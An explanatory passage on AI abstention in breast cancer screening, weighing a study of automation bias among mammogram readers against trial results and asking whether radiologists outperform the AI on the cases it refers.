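Critics of abstention argue that overloaded reviewers may not reach every referred case and that reviewers are subject to automation bias. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

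The test set contained far more AI mistakes than readers would meet in practice, so the results do not show that AI makes screening worse overall. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was higher with AI support. But an AI that abstains when uncertain can still make confident errors, and the label "reliable negative" could make readers even less likely to catch them.

Who is right in this dispute depends on whether people do better than the system on the cases it refers. Verboom told AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure about. In the earlier example, the detector would have missed six of the 15 positives it referred. If tired reviewers missed seven of them, the whole process would miss 11%, more than if the detector had never abstained. The Dutch replay can't rule this out, because it used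 readings from ordinary screening, not from radiologists reading only the doubtful exams.
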